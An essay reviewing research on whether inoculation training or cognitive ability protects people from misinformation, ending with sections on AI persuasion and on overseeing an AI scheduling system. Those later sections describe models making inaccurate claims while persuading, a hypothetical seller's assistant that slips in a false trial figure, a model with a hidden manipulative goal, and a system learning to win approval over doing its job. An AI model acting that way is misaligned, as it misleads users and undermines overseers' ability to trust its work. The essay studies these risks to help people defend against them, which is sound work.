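Verbal intelligence better predicts resistance to empty statements that sound profound, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, by Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, combined 46 experiments in which people rated how profound such sentences were. The experiments covered more than 13,600 people, according to Dolan (2025) in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*. People with higher verbal intelligence rated the sentences as less profound, as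 did people with better arithmetic. Of the three abilities studied, cognitive reflection had the strongest relationship with the ratings.

High scorers could just be harder to impress. Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, argue against this because thinking style was less clearly related to how people rated meaningful proverbs and plain facts. But the later meta-analysis found that people who are impressed by empty sentences also tend to find motivational quotations and mundane remarks profound, so some of the difference probably comes from a general readiness to see depth in things. Calling a vague sentence profound is also fairly harmless compared with believing a specific false claim, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well verbal intelligence would protect someone against a competent liar.

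### Are clever people easier to fool?

Most of the evidence suggests that clever people are harder to fool, contrary to the popular idea that they can talk themselves into anything. Rhodes and Wood found that more intelligent people were harder to influence, and people with high CRT scores are better at telling true headlines from false ones. They are also less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, found an average correlation of −0.19 across 145 samples.

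*Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which the people worst at spotting statements that sound profound but mean nothing tended to overestimate their skill and think they were better at it than others. This suggests that overconfidence is not mainly a problem of clever people.

More plausibly, clever people are not reliably less partial to their own side, and they may be slightly more so. Cleverness is therefore not a good reason to trust a friend to be fair about politics. Clever people will probably believe fewer false stories than other people, but they may be no more willing to accept a true one that embarrasses their party.

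This research has largely not tested the case that worried McGuire, in which only people of high cognitive ability understand the message. Anyone can understand a headline, so experiments with headlines can't test it. Researchers would have to give people of varying ability long, technical arguments, some of them subtly wrong, and measure both understanding and belief. Able people might be the easiest to mislead on some subjects, because others wouldn't follow the argument far enough to be persuaded.

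### What the correlations can't show

The largest estimate of how much ability helps comes from the CRT, which overlaps heavily with intelligence tests but is not one. Sultan and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the CRT measures. High scorers might be making more effort, overriding their first impressions, or remembering more useful facts, such as which news sources are reliable. In the pooled experiments, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the source was shown (β = 0.44), and seeing the source would help people who know the sources most.

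Effort is a particular problem for online studies. Participants who rush through the questions will do badly on both the CRT and the headlines, which produces a correlation between the two scores even if ability has no effect on judgment. People recruited through the online platform MTurk were much better at telling true headlines from false ones than people recruited through another platform, Lucid (β = 0.60). That difference is nearly as large as the one between high and low CRT scorers, and Sultan and colleagues mention engagement with the task as one possible cause. Attention checks remove some careless participants but miss those who are only slightly careless.

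Missing data also make the CRT estimate somewhat less certain. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT scores, and the researchers filled the gaps with the average score, so the estimate depends on the other 23.

None of these studies can show that ability itself causes better judgment, because researchers can't assign people to be more intelligent. People who score well may also read better newspapers, have better-informed friends or know more about politics. The time-limit experiment assigned people at random, so it shows that having less time makes judgment worse, but not what would happen if the same people became better at reasoning.

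Whether this matters depends on the hospital's goal. If it only wants to choose managers who are hard to mislead, it can use the test without knowing why high scorers judge headlines better, as long as they also judge sales letters better. If it wants to improve its current managers by having them practice logic puzzles, it needs evidence that this practice improves judgment, which a correlation between test scores and headline ratings doesn't provide.

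## Which protects more when the two are set side by side?

The hospital could send its managers on a course, or it could hire managers who do well on reasoning tests. To choose, it needs to know which has the larger effect and whether the course works equally well for everyone. A course that helped only strong reasoners would do little for the managers who most needed it, while one that helped weak reasoners most could partly make up for their lower ability.

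### Does training help able people more?

Researchers answer this by testing for an interaction, that is, whether the gap between trained and untrained people widens or narrows as another trait increases. Roozenbeek and colleagues asked participants about education in all six of their video experiments, and in five they also gave them the three-problem CRT and four numeracy questions. None of these traits consistently changed how much the videos helped, nor did age, politics or news habits.

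The experiments could have missed a moderate difference. Suppose a video raises technique recognition by 0.6 standard deviations among people who score one standard deviation above average on the CRT, and by 0.4 among people who score one below. The video's effect then grows by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of CRT score. With about 1,080 people, a single experiment has little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting that. About two of the five experiments would have found it, and researchers could reasonably have called the results inconsistent. But if the videos had helped only good reasoners, the experiments would almost certainly have shown it.

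In the network meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, good reasoners were better and more suspicious judges even without training. The supplement shows that among untrained people, higher CRT scores went with better discrimination (0.40) and more readiness to call items false (0.31). This seems to explain why the abstract reports that people with greater analytical thinking "showed improved discrimination ability" after the interventions but adopted a stricter criterion, which sounds as if training helped them more.

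There was no sign that inoculation added to high CRT scorers' advantage (interaction estimate −0.08, plausible range −0.28 to 0.12). It didn't clearly make high scorers any more suspicious than low scorers either (0.11, from −0.12 to 0.34). These ranges are wide because few people in the analysis had received inoculation and about 36 percent of the CRT scores were missing.

Age made a clearer difference. Inoculation's effect on d′ was 0.22 smaller among people aged 30 to 49 than among those aged 18 to 29, and 0.24 smaller among people over 50. Perhaps older people had less to learn, since those over 50 were slightly better judges without training. But the analysts tested dozens of interactions, some of which would look significant by chance, and the video experiments found no consistent effect of age. Inoculation increased suspicion more among people with higher degrees than among people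 who had not gone beyond high school (0.20, from 0.01 to 0.38), but its effect on discrimination did not clearly differ between the two groups.

Overconfidence may matter more than reasoning ability. In *Does overconfidence undermine misinformation interventions?*, Binnendyk, Wang and colleagues gave about half of 1,000 people an inoculation and had everyone rate ten posts, some manipulative and some neutral. They also measured each person's general tendency to be overconfident. Overconfident people were worse at telling the two kinds of post apart and gained less from the training. The training improved discernment by 0.75 at the zero point of the overconfidence scale, and each additional unit of overconfidence reduced that benefit by 0.23. The evidence for this interaction is weak (p = 0.042), and Binnendyk and colleagues call the effect modest. If the interaction is real, overconfident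 managers would gain less from a course, and they are probably also the least likely to sign up for a voluntary one.

Apart from differences linked to overconfidence, there is little sign that training helps some people much more than others. The benefits of training and ability therefore seem roughly to add up, so a hospital that could afford both would have no reason to choose only one.

### Putting both on one scale

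If the hospital can afford only one, it needs to compare the sizes of the two effects, which studies report in different units. The simplest common unit is d′. In the headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, people two standard deviations apart on the CRT differed in d′ by 0.66, with a plausible range from 0.52 to 0.81.

That reading depends on the link function, the formula that turns the model's predictions into probabilities. Sultan and colleagues used a probit link, which is based on the same bell curve as signal detection theory, so their coefficients are already differences in d′. With the more familiar logit link, the same data would have given a number more than one and a half times as large. For one standard deviation, the difference is half the published figure:

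0.66 ÷ 2 = 0.33, with a range from 0.26 to 0.41

The estimate for inoculation in the network meta-analysis is 0.00, with a range from −0.13 to 0.14. The difference between the two estimates is 0.33. Their standard errors are about 0.037 and 0.067, and independent errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(0.037² + 0.067²) ≈ 0.077

The advantage of one standard deviation in CRT score over inoculation has a 95 percent range of about 0.18 to 0.48 in d′. Someone with the average d′ of 1.19 and no leaning toward "true" or "false" judges about 72 percent of headlines correctly. For someone whose CRT score is one standard deviation higher, the figure is 78 percent. Inoculation at the top of its range would raise the 72 percent to 75 percent.

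This calculation could be unfair to training, since Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation improves discrimination. The CRT figure may also be too high. The network meta-analysis has its own estimate of 0.40, but its supplement doesn't state the unit. If CRT scores were standardized, 0.40 is the difference for one standard deviation. If they were the proportion of correct answers, a standard deviation would probably be about a third, and the difference would be only about 0.13, which is about the top of the range for inoculation.

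The comparison is more favorable to training if it uses the original video experiments, which measured effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A correlation can be expressed in the same units. If CRT scores correlate at 0.30 with discrimination, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the CRT will be, on average, 0.30 standard deviations better at discriminating.

| Comparison | What people judged | Difference in standard deviations |
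|---|---|---|
| Original videos against no training | Whether posts used the technique | 0.28 to 0.68 (average 0.53) |
| Original videos against no training | Whether posts were trustworthy | 0.10 to 0.44 (average 0.25) |
| Newer videos against no training | Whether posts were manipulative | 0.02 to 0.23 (average 0.14) |
| CRT score one standard deviation higher | Whether news or health claims were true | 0.18 to 0.32 |

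*The video figures are for discernment, measured minutes after watching. The CRT figures are the correlations in the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues and the study at Chilean universities.*

On this scale, an original video improved recognition of its technique by more than the largest CRT figure in the table. Its effect on trust was about as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation of CRT score. The newer videos had smaller effects. Training therefore protects more when people are tested on the technique they were just taught, but ability probably protects more when they have to judge what is true.

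The table still favors training, because the viewers had just had a lesson on what the test would cover, while the high CRT scorers had no preparation for the headlines. A fairer comparison would use the same people and the same test for both defenses. The 2022 video experiments make this possible, since five of them measured both CRT scores and technique recognition, and their data are public.

The two kinds of number also measure different things. Roozenbeek and colleagues randomly assigned people to the videos, so the groups were alike at the start, and any difference beyond chance came from the video. The CRT figures are correlations, which may partly reflect knowledge or effort. The 0.33 from the headline experiments is a reasonable guide to how a high scorer will compare with an average one, but not to the effect of raising a manager's score.

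Hiring managers with one more standard deviation of ability also takes more effort than showing a 90-second video. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, so the hospital would have to test four applicants for every post and hire the top scorer, whatever their other strengths. People who apply to manage hospitals probably differ less in reasoning than the general population, so the gain in judgment would be smaller than 0.33.

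### Historians, students and fact checkers

A short video is a weak form of training, and one standard deviation is a modest difference in ability. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, came closer to comparing high ability with a thoroughly practiced method. They watched 45 people judge information on the live internet: ten history professors, ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Nobody took an intelligence test, but Stanford was rejecting 95 percent of its applicants, and nearly all the students it admitted had scored above the 90th percentile on the SAT, a college entrance test that correlates strongly with intelligence.

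The participants thought aloud, and the researchers told them to work as they normally would, including leaving the page. One task was to judge two articles on school bullying, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and one from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, references and a doctor's name, and it advised schools not to focus anti-bullying programs on any particular group.

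All ten fact checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students chose the breakaway group.

| Task | Top score | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the breakaway group's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging a site about the minimum wage | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
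| Finding out who paid for a lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

*Average scores for the quality of people's conclusions.*

The fact checkers succeeded by leaving a page almost at once to see what others said about its source, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One spent eight seconds on the breakaway group's page before searching for its name, and learned from Wikipedia why the group had formed. When he returned to the article more than a minute later, he recognized that its advice against singling out any group was aimed at programs protecting gay students.

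Most historians and students read vertically instead, staying on the site and looking for signs of quality. Students praised the layout and the lack of advertisements. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, which included respected journals. Historians are trained to ask who wrote a document and why. But most of them looked for the answer on a page the group had designed, so reading it more carefully mainly showed them more of what the group wanted them to see.

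The minimum-wage task shows how much this can matter. The website argued that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs, and it described its parent organization, the Employment Policies Institute, as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the website and the institute. Every fact checker discovered this, compared with six of the ten historians and 40 percent of the students. Fact checkers found the parent organization in 51 seconds on average, historians in 3 minutes 40 seconds, and students in more than five minutes. Most of the students needed a prompt from the researchers.

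On that task, the fact checkers' average score was about 2.6 standard deviations above the students', while the historians' was about 0.6 above. No inoculation video has had an effect close to 2.6, though that figure is imprecise because the groups were so small. The fact checkers also got full marks for recognizing the Academy as trustworthy, so they weren't simply more suspicious.

The gap was smaller in the lawsuit task, in which people had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine schoolchildren suing the state of California. The students were the fastest at it, although they relied more often on partisan websites. They could evidently search when asked, but in the other tasks many of them didn't think to investigate the source because the page looked respectable. Part of the fact checkers' advantage may therefore be a simple habit that others could learn quickly.

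Other parts would take longer to learn. One historian did try to investigate the minimum-wage site, but typed its name as separate words and got a page of results from the organization itself. Fact checkers knew how to search for an exact phrase and scanned the results before clicking. They also knew which publications lean left or right, and that being a nonprofit doesn't make an organization impartial.

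A comparison of professions can't separate the method from everything else that comes with the job. Fact checkers have practiced for years, know many sources, and could lose their jobs over a mistake. The work may also attract people who were skeptical to begin with. Fact checkers could be just as intelligent as the students, in which case the study compares able people with and without a method. The tasks also suited the fact checkers, because the researchers chose sites with hidden or easily missed agendas and gave points for discovering who was behind the sites.

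Two of the historians left the pages quickly and investigated the sources as fact checkers do, and they saw through the breakaway group while most of their colleagues did not. This is some evidence that the method itself matters, since a career in fact-checking can't explain their success. But two people are too few to rule out other explanations, such as greater experience with the internet.

The study is good evidence that people with high ability can fail badly without a suitable method. It is weaker evidence for training, since nobody was assigned to learn lateral reading. It also offers little evidence about inoculation, which mostly teaches people to look for warning signs in the message itself. A manager who read laterally would spend less time on the seller's letter and more time calling hospitals that had bought the system.

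### Catching liars

Research on lie detection also compares professionals with everyone else. In a typical experiment, people watch or read statements, about half of them lies, and judge which are true, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined studies of how accuracy relates to personal traits. Police officers, judges and other professionals were right about 56 percent of the time, and students and other citizens about 54 percent. Education, age, experience and confidence were each almost unrelated to accuracy. Education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, so this is weak evidence about cognitive ability.

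The contrast with the fact checkers suggests that experience helps only when people can learn of their mistakes. A fact checker can usually find out whether a claim was true, but a police officer who believes a lie may never learn of it and so has little chance to improve. People's behavior also gives few reliable signs of lying, so even an intelligent observer has little to reason from.

Training did somewhat better. Hauch and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 controlled studies and found that training improved accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations on average. Trained people got better at recognizing lies (0.42) but hardly any better at recognizing true statements (0.06). They became more suspicious, but they also got better at telling lies from truth, since suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognizing true statements.

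Training helped most when it taught people to examine what someone said, and much less when it covered gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice. This is mildly encouraging for a manager who has only the seller's letter. However, most of these studies involved people lying about events or opinions, and a sales letter can mislead without containing a lie.

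## Does the training help against manipulation that does not use the taught techniques?

A misleading letter may also contain none of the techniques that inoculation teaches people to spot. It can be calm and courteous and cite real sources. A manager who has learned to look for these techniques could accept such a letter and reject an honest one because it sounds alarmed.

### Do misleading messages have a style of their own?

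Sander van der Linden told The Psychologist that if misinformation behaves like a virus, "then we can also create a vaccine". A vaccine against misinformation in general has to target features that most misinformation shares. For van der Linden, these are the six techniques taught in Bad News.

In a review of van der Linden's book *Foolproof* for Boston Review, the philosopher Dan Williams rejects the idea that people can recognize misinformation by its techniques. He argues that whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on its wording, so nobody can find out whether an election was rigged by studying a sentence that says it was. Honest people also use the techniques. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is highly emotional, and most progressive movements have polarized opinion. Some conspiracies are real, such as the one among senior Catholic clergy to hide child abuse. Even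 *Foolproof* tries to discredit people who spread misinformation.

Williams adds that some of the most effective ways to mislead can't be detected from the message alone. Cherry-picking, for example, presents only real facts, and the reader never sees the ones left out. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the true story about the doctor who died after vaccination got several times as many views on Facebook as all the COVID-19 links Facebook had flagged as misinformation combined.

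Defenders of the virus comparison point out that epidemic models fit the spread of misinformation well. The Skeptic's *The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed* accepts this but notes that social scientists also use such models for many other things. These models describe how stories spread between people, so a good fit doesn't show whether false stories look different from true ones.

van der Linden and colleagues have a better reply. They concede that a message can be emotional without being fallacious, but they cite several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content. They also argue that anyone with a sound case can make it without exploiting people's feelings. On this view, emotional language is a warning sign, and readers must still decide for themselves whether the claim is true.

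A warning sign is less useful when misinformation is rare. Suppose 60 percent of false stories are emotional, compared with 30 percent of true ones. If half of all stories are false, an emotional story has a 67 percent chance of being false. But *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fake news makes up less than 1 percent of what Americans consume each day. If 1 percent of 10,000 stories are false, 60 false stories and 2,970 true ones are emotional. A reader who dismissed every emotional story would reject about 50 true ones for each false one.

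Sales letters are probably misleading more often than news is, so the sign should be more useful to the hospital manager. But it would become less useful if sellers learned what managers were looking for and wrote more calmly.

Researchers often write the test items themselves, which hides this problem. One invented tweet, meant to illustrate conspiracy theories, claimed that a few rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin and ended with the hashtag #InvestigateNow. Van der Linden invents items because people might remember whether a real story was true. This concern is fair, but when the same team writes the lesson and the test, the test will probably fit the lesson better than real misinformation would. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* partly answers this criticism, because players still became warier of misinformation when the examples were real.

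### Separating emotional wording from falsehood

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning to spot a technique helps people judge what is true. Its five studies, with 7,286 participants, used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotional. In an example from ScienceBlog's *Study*, one version of a true headline said that New York City was requiring its workers to be vaccinated, and the other said that thousands were "being forced to take the jab".

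People who watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation got better at recognizing it, but not at telling true headlines from false ones. An accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about accuracy, didn't improve judgments of truth on its own either.

Combining the video with a few seconds of reminders before and after it did help, by increasing belief in true headlines. ScienceBlog puts the improvement in identifying true headlines at up to 10 percent. In Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a ‘prebunking’ technique*, Pennycook explains that the reminders led people to think about truth and falsehood while they learned about the technique. The increase in belief is useful because people already tend to doubt true news slightly too much.

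The failure of the video alone is weaker evidence against inoculation than it may seem. In at least one of the studies, half of the true headlines and half of the false ones that each person saw were emotional. Even perfect spotting of emotional wording would not have helped people tell true from false, because the researchers had removed the link between emotion and falsehood on which van der Linden and colleagues rely. The result does count against the hope that the video improves people's judgment in some other way, such as by getting them to read more carefully, but it doesn't show what happens where emotional stories really are more often false. Pennycook also says that whether greater sensitivity to emotion is good depends on what people see in the real world. The team included Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had worked on the original video study, so the result did not come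 only from critics.

Untrained people already seem to treat emotional wording as a warning sign. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with about 1,000 people, who read false claims in either emotional or plain wording. People believed the emotional versions less, by 4 percent in one experiment and 10 percent in the other, unless they saw a fact-check first. Phillips and colleagues also reanalyzed answers from 509 people from the control group of one of Pennycook's studies. Emotional wording lowered belief in both true and false headlines, but 2.5 times as much for the false ones.

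A video about emotional language therefore teaches people something many already partly know. The result also gives skilled liars a reason to sound calm. On X (formerly Twitter), posts with more emotional language got more likes and retweets, so emotional language may be better for getting attention than for getting people to believe a post.

### Techniques and topics that the training left out

Technique-based training carries over to new topics fairly well. In the original video experiments, viewers recognized the techniques even though none of the posts was on a topic from the videos. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls this approach "broad-spectrum" because it isn't tied to particular claims or topics.

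There is less evidence that protection carries over to new techniques. McPhedran and colleagues cite earlier research in which games protected players against techniques the games had not taught. Biddlestone and colleagues found that their straw man video helped people spot whataboutism. But the YouTube viewers had trouble with the heartwarming airline headline, which suggests that a lesson can fail to carry over even to another use of the same technique.

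If training makes people more suspicious of everything, it can look as if it carries over to untaught techniques unless the study also includes honest posts, as the straw man experiment did. But that experiment's whataboutism result was one of many comparisons, and whataboutism is also a rhetorical trick. Someone who learns to notice one kind of evasion might well notice another and still miss a wrong number in a plain sentence.

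### What people do in a social media feed

Most experiments ask people directly whether a post is manipulative, which reminds them to use what they have learned. Two teams instead built imitation social media sites, watched what people did there, and got different results.

McPhedran and colleagues showed 2,430 British adults 15 real posts containing misinformation and 15 legitimate ones. The false posts included a video recommending hydrogen peroxide for treating cancer and a doctored photograph of a politician wearing military medals. One group first read a checklist for judging a post's source, purpose, accuracy, relevance and format. Its questions included whether the person posting had relevant expertise and whether another source said the opposite.

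People who had read the checklist liked or loved false posts about half as often as the control group, and legitimate posts 15 percent less often. The larger drop for false posts suggests better judgment as well as more caution. But the effect varied widely between false posts, and people saw each post on its own screen, which made it easier to stop and think.

The checklist also seems to have helped less reflective people most. In the control group, each extra point on two cognitive reflection tests lowered the odds of reacting to a false post by 18 percent. Among people who had read the checklist, each point lowered the odds by only 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. This is one of the few signs that training can partly make up for weaker reasoning. However, "reacting" included clicking the angry and laughing faces, which someone might do without believing the post.

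*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the emotional-language video by Roozenbeek and colleagues. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a feed, liking and sharing posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the inoculation video or an unrelated one about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

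| Posts in the feed | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|
| 120 real tweets | None detected |
| 80 real tweets | None detected |
| 80 invented posts, using five manipulation techniques or none | None detected |
| 54 invented posts, using emotional manipulation or none | Less sharing (d = 0.16) |

The video reduced sharing only when all the manipulation in the feed was emotional. That effect is close to the 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues found for sharing. Wang and colleagues conclude that people have trouble applying the lesson when nothing prompts them to and other content competes for their attention. They also found weak evidence that the video affected how people engaged with posts that used techniques it had not taught.

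The experiments with real tweets are not a very fair test. Many of the tweets were about things like travel, religion or life advice, and an emotional tweet about a holiday need not be manipulative, so someone who still liked it after watching the video had not necessarily forgotten the lesson. The result from the feed with five techniques is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its emotional posts came from the experiments in which the video had worked. But the typical person shared only one post from that feed, so sharing could not fall much, and Wang and colleagues did not ask what people believed.

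The two teams' results are compatible because they taught different skills. McPhedran and colleagues taught people to ask who was speaking and whether the claim was accurate, and then compared false posts with legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues taught people to notice a tone of voice. A checklist about sources and evidence can help with a calmly worded falsehood, but a lesson about tone doesn't, because the tone people learned to notice is absent.

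### How AI systems persuade

Persuasive AI systems may rely more on facts, or what look like facts, than on rhetorical tricks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

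Each model randomly received one of eight prompts. One simply told it to be as persuasive as it could, while others told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The prompt to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple prompt, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

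Hackenburg and colleagues also counted 466,769 checkable claims and used an AI system with web search to rate their accuracy. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Across the prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was prompted to provide facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate.

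Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training:

| | Average | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

*The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.*

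The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasion also did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A listener looking for an intention to deceive may therefore find none and still come away with six or seven false beliefs.

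The experiments don't show that AI systems avoid the techniques that inoculation teaches. A model told to give facts can also use emotional language, and the prompt may have changed more than the number of claims. The experiments also used models available by May 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if persuasion depends mainly on the amount of information, AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. The title of a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that AI has already overtaken some of them.

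### A polite argument with a false number in it

Suppose the company that sells the scheduling system has an AI assistant on its website, and the hospital manager asks it whether the system is worth the money. The assistant replies:

> That depends on your figures. You have 40,000 outpatient appointments a year, and patients miss about 8 percent of them, or 3,200. In a trial at twelve hospitals, our system and its text-message reminders cut missed appointments by a quarter. For you, that would be 800 a year, worth $120,000 at $150 each. The license costs $90,000. There are drawbacks. Your 100 booking staff would each need two days of training, and some hospitals prefer to keep their current software for another year.

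One of these claims is false. The trial found that missed appointments fell by a tenth, not a quarter.

A manager who has learned the six techniques from Bad News would find none of them here. The assistant speaks openly for the seller, so it isn't impersonating anyone. It doesn't try to frighten the manager, set groups against each other, hint at a conspiracy, attack critics or provoke a quarrel. It also mentions the option of waiting, so it doesn't present a false dichotomy. If the training has also made the manager more suspicious in general, they may reject the offer, but they would then be just as likely to reject an honest seller whose system really did cut missed appointments by a quarter.

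A manager who reasons well might see several weaknesses without looking anything up. The calculation leaves out the cost of training. If a day of a clerk's time costs $200, two days for 100 clerks cost $40,000, more than the $30,000 the hospital would gain in the first year. The reminders may also account for most of the improvement, and the hospital could send reminders by text without buying the system.

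This manager could also work out how large a reduction in missed appointments the trial has to show. The license costs as much as 600 missed appointments, so even before training costs, the system pays for itself only if missed appointments fall by at least 600 out of 3,200, or about 19 percent.

But reasoning alone would not reveal that the figure is wrong, because a fall of a quarter is plausible and the arithmetic that follows from it is correct. A manager who can follow the arithmetic might even find the case more convincing than one who can't, as McGuire's theory would predict. Only someone who looks up the trial or calls the hospitals that took part will learn that the real fall was a tenth. A fall of a tenth would save 320 appointments, worth $48,000, and the hospital would lose $42,000 a year on the license.

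Checking the trial wouldn't be enough if the seller had cherry-picked it. Suppose the figure of a quarter were correct, but three other trials had found no improvement. All twelve hospitals would still confirm what the assistant said, so the manager would have to search for other evidence about the system, as the fact checkers did when they read laterally.

The manager has only a few figures to check here, but checking every claim in a nine-minute conversation with 22 claims would take far longer than the conversation did. Once the manager works out that the purchase depends on a fall of at least 19 percent, they know which claim to check first.

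## Would training or intelligence protect a person who oversees an AI system?

Suppose the hospital buys the scheduling system, and the manager now oversees its AI by approving or rejecting its recommendations about staff, operating rooms and waiting lists. This job differs from rating headlines in ways that affect both defenses.

An AI system's recommendation may come with ten pages of reasoning in which a single bad step spoils the conclusion, whereas a headline is one sentence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that even experts often have trouble verifying AI systems' solutions. Most of what an overseer reads is honest, whereas in misinformation experiments half or more of the items are often false. A manager who reads the same system's work every day can learn its patterns, but may also get used to approving the work.

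Unlike headlines, AI systems can also adapt to their readers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot can change its arguments during a conversation and use what the person has revealed. Developers may also use people's ratings to train a system to give answers that people rate highly, which can reward agreeable answers as well as correct ones. A system could therefore get better at winning the manager's approval without getting better at scheduling, even if nobody intended it to.

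### When manipulation is rare

Suppose the system writes 1,000 recommendations a year, and 20 of them are manipulative. The three imaginary judges from the first section would do as follows:

| Judge | Manipulative ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Total flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 294 | 306 | 3.9% |
| Merely more suspicious | 15 | 441 | 456 | 3.3% |
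| Better at discriminating | 15 | 245 | 260 | 5.8% |

If the hospital spends 20 minutes investigating each flag, the untrained judge's flags take 102 hours, the suspicious judge's 152 and the discriminating judge's 87. The suspicious judge raises 150 more flags than the untrained one, and 3 of them are correct. That is 2 percent, the same as the share of manipulative recommendations among all 1,000, so the extra flags are no more accurate than flags placed at random.

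The suspicious judge wrongly flags 49 additional honest recommendations for each additional manipulative one it catches. If the hospital rejects everything the judge flags, the added suspicion is worthwhile only if approving a manipulative recommendation is more than 49 times as harmful as rejecting an honest one. That could be true of a system that controls drug doses, but it is less likely for one that books appointments.

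Suspicion may have other drawbacks too. A manager who investigates 30 flags and finds one real problem may start to skim the rest. If the developers train the system on a suspicious manager's verdicts, the training would penalize 441 honest answers along with 15 manipulative ones. The system would then learn mostly to avoid whatever makes honest answers look suspicious, such as admitting a risk.

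Even the discriminating judge is wrong about 94 percent of the recommendations they flag. To catch 15 of the 20 manipulative recommendations and have half of all flags be correct, a judge could flag only 15 of the 980 honest ones. That requires a d′ of about 2.8, while people with high CRT scores reached about 1.5 when judging headlines.

### Has anyone trained overseers to recognize manipulation?

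No published experiment seems to have trained overseers to recognize manipulation and then tested whether they catch more of it in an AI system's work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) explores whether a role-playing lesson in how language models learn affects AI persuasion, but the lesson is about AI in general and doesn't include practice in checking an AI system's work.

In the experiment closest to this situation, Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a hidden harmful goal. Some people used DISARM, an interface that labeled the model's manipulative tactics as they occurred, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less toward the model's goal than those of people without the labels.

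Like inoculation, the labels name a technique and explain how it works. But they appeared during the manipulation, so people didn't have to recognize it for themselves, and the experiment can't show whether the protection would last once the labels were gone. Everyone also talked with a manipulative model, so we don't know how much good advice the labels would have led people to reject from an honest one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated warnings can cause broad distrust.

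### Lessons, warnings and feedback

Other researchers have tried to teach people about AI errors, which need not involve manipulation. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. Another 17 read only a general introduction. The students then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

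The students who had the lesson accepted 49 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 percent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 37 percent of the correct answers, compared with 19 percent in the control group, a statistically significant difference. So the lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

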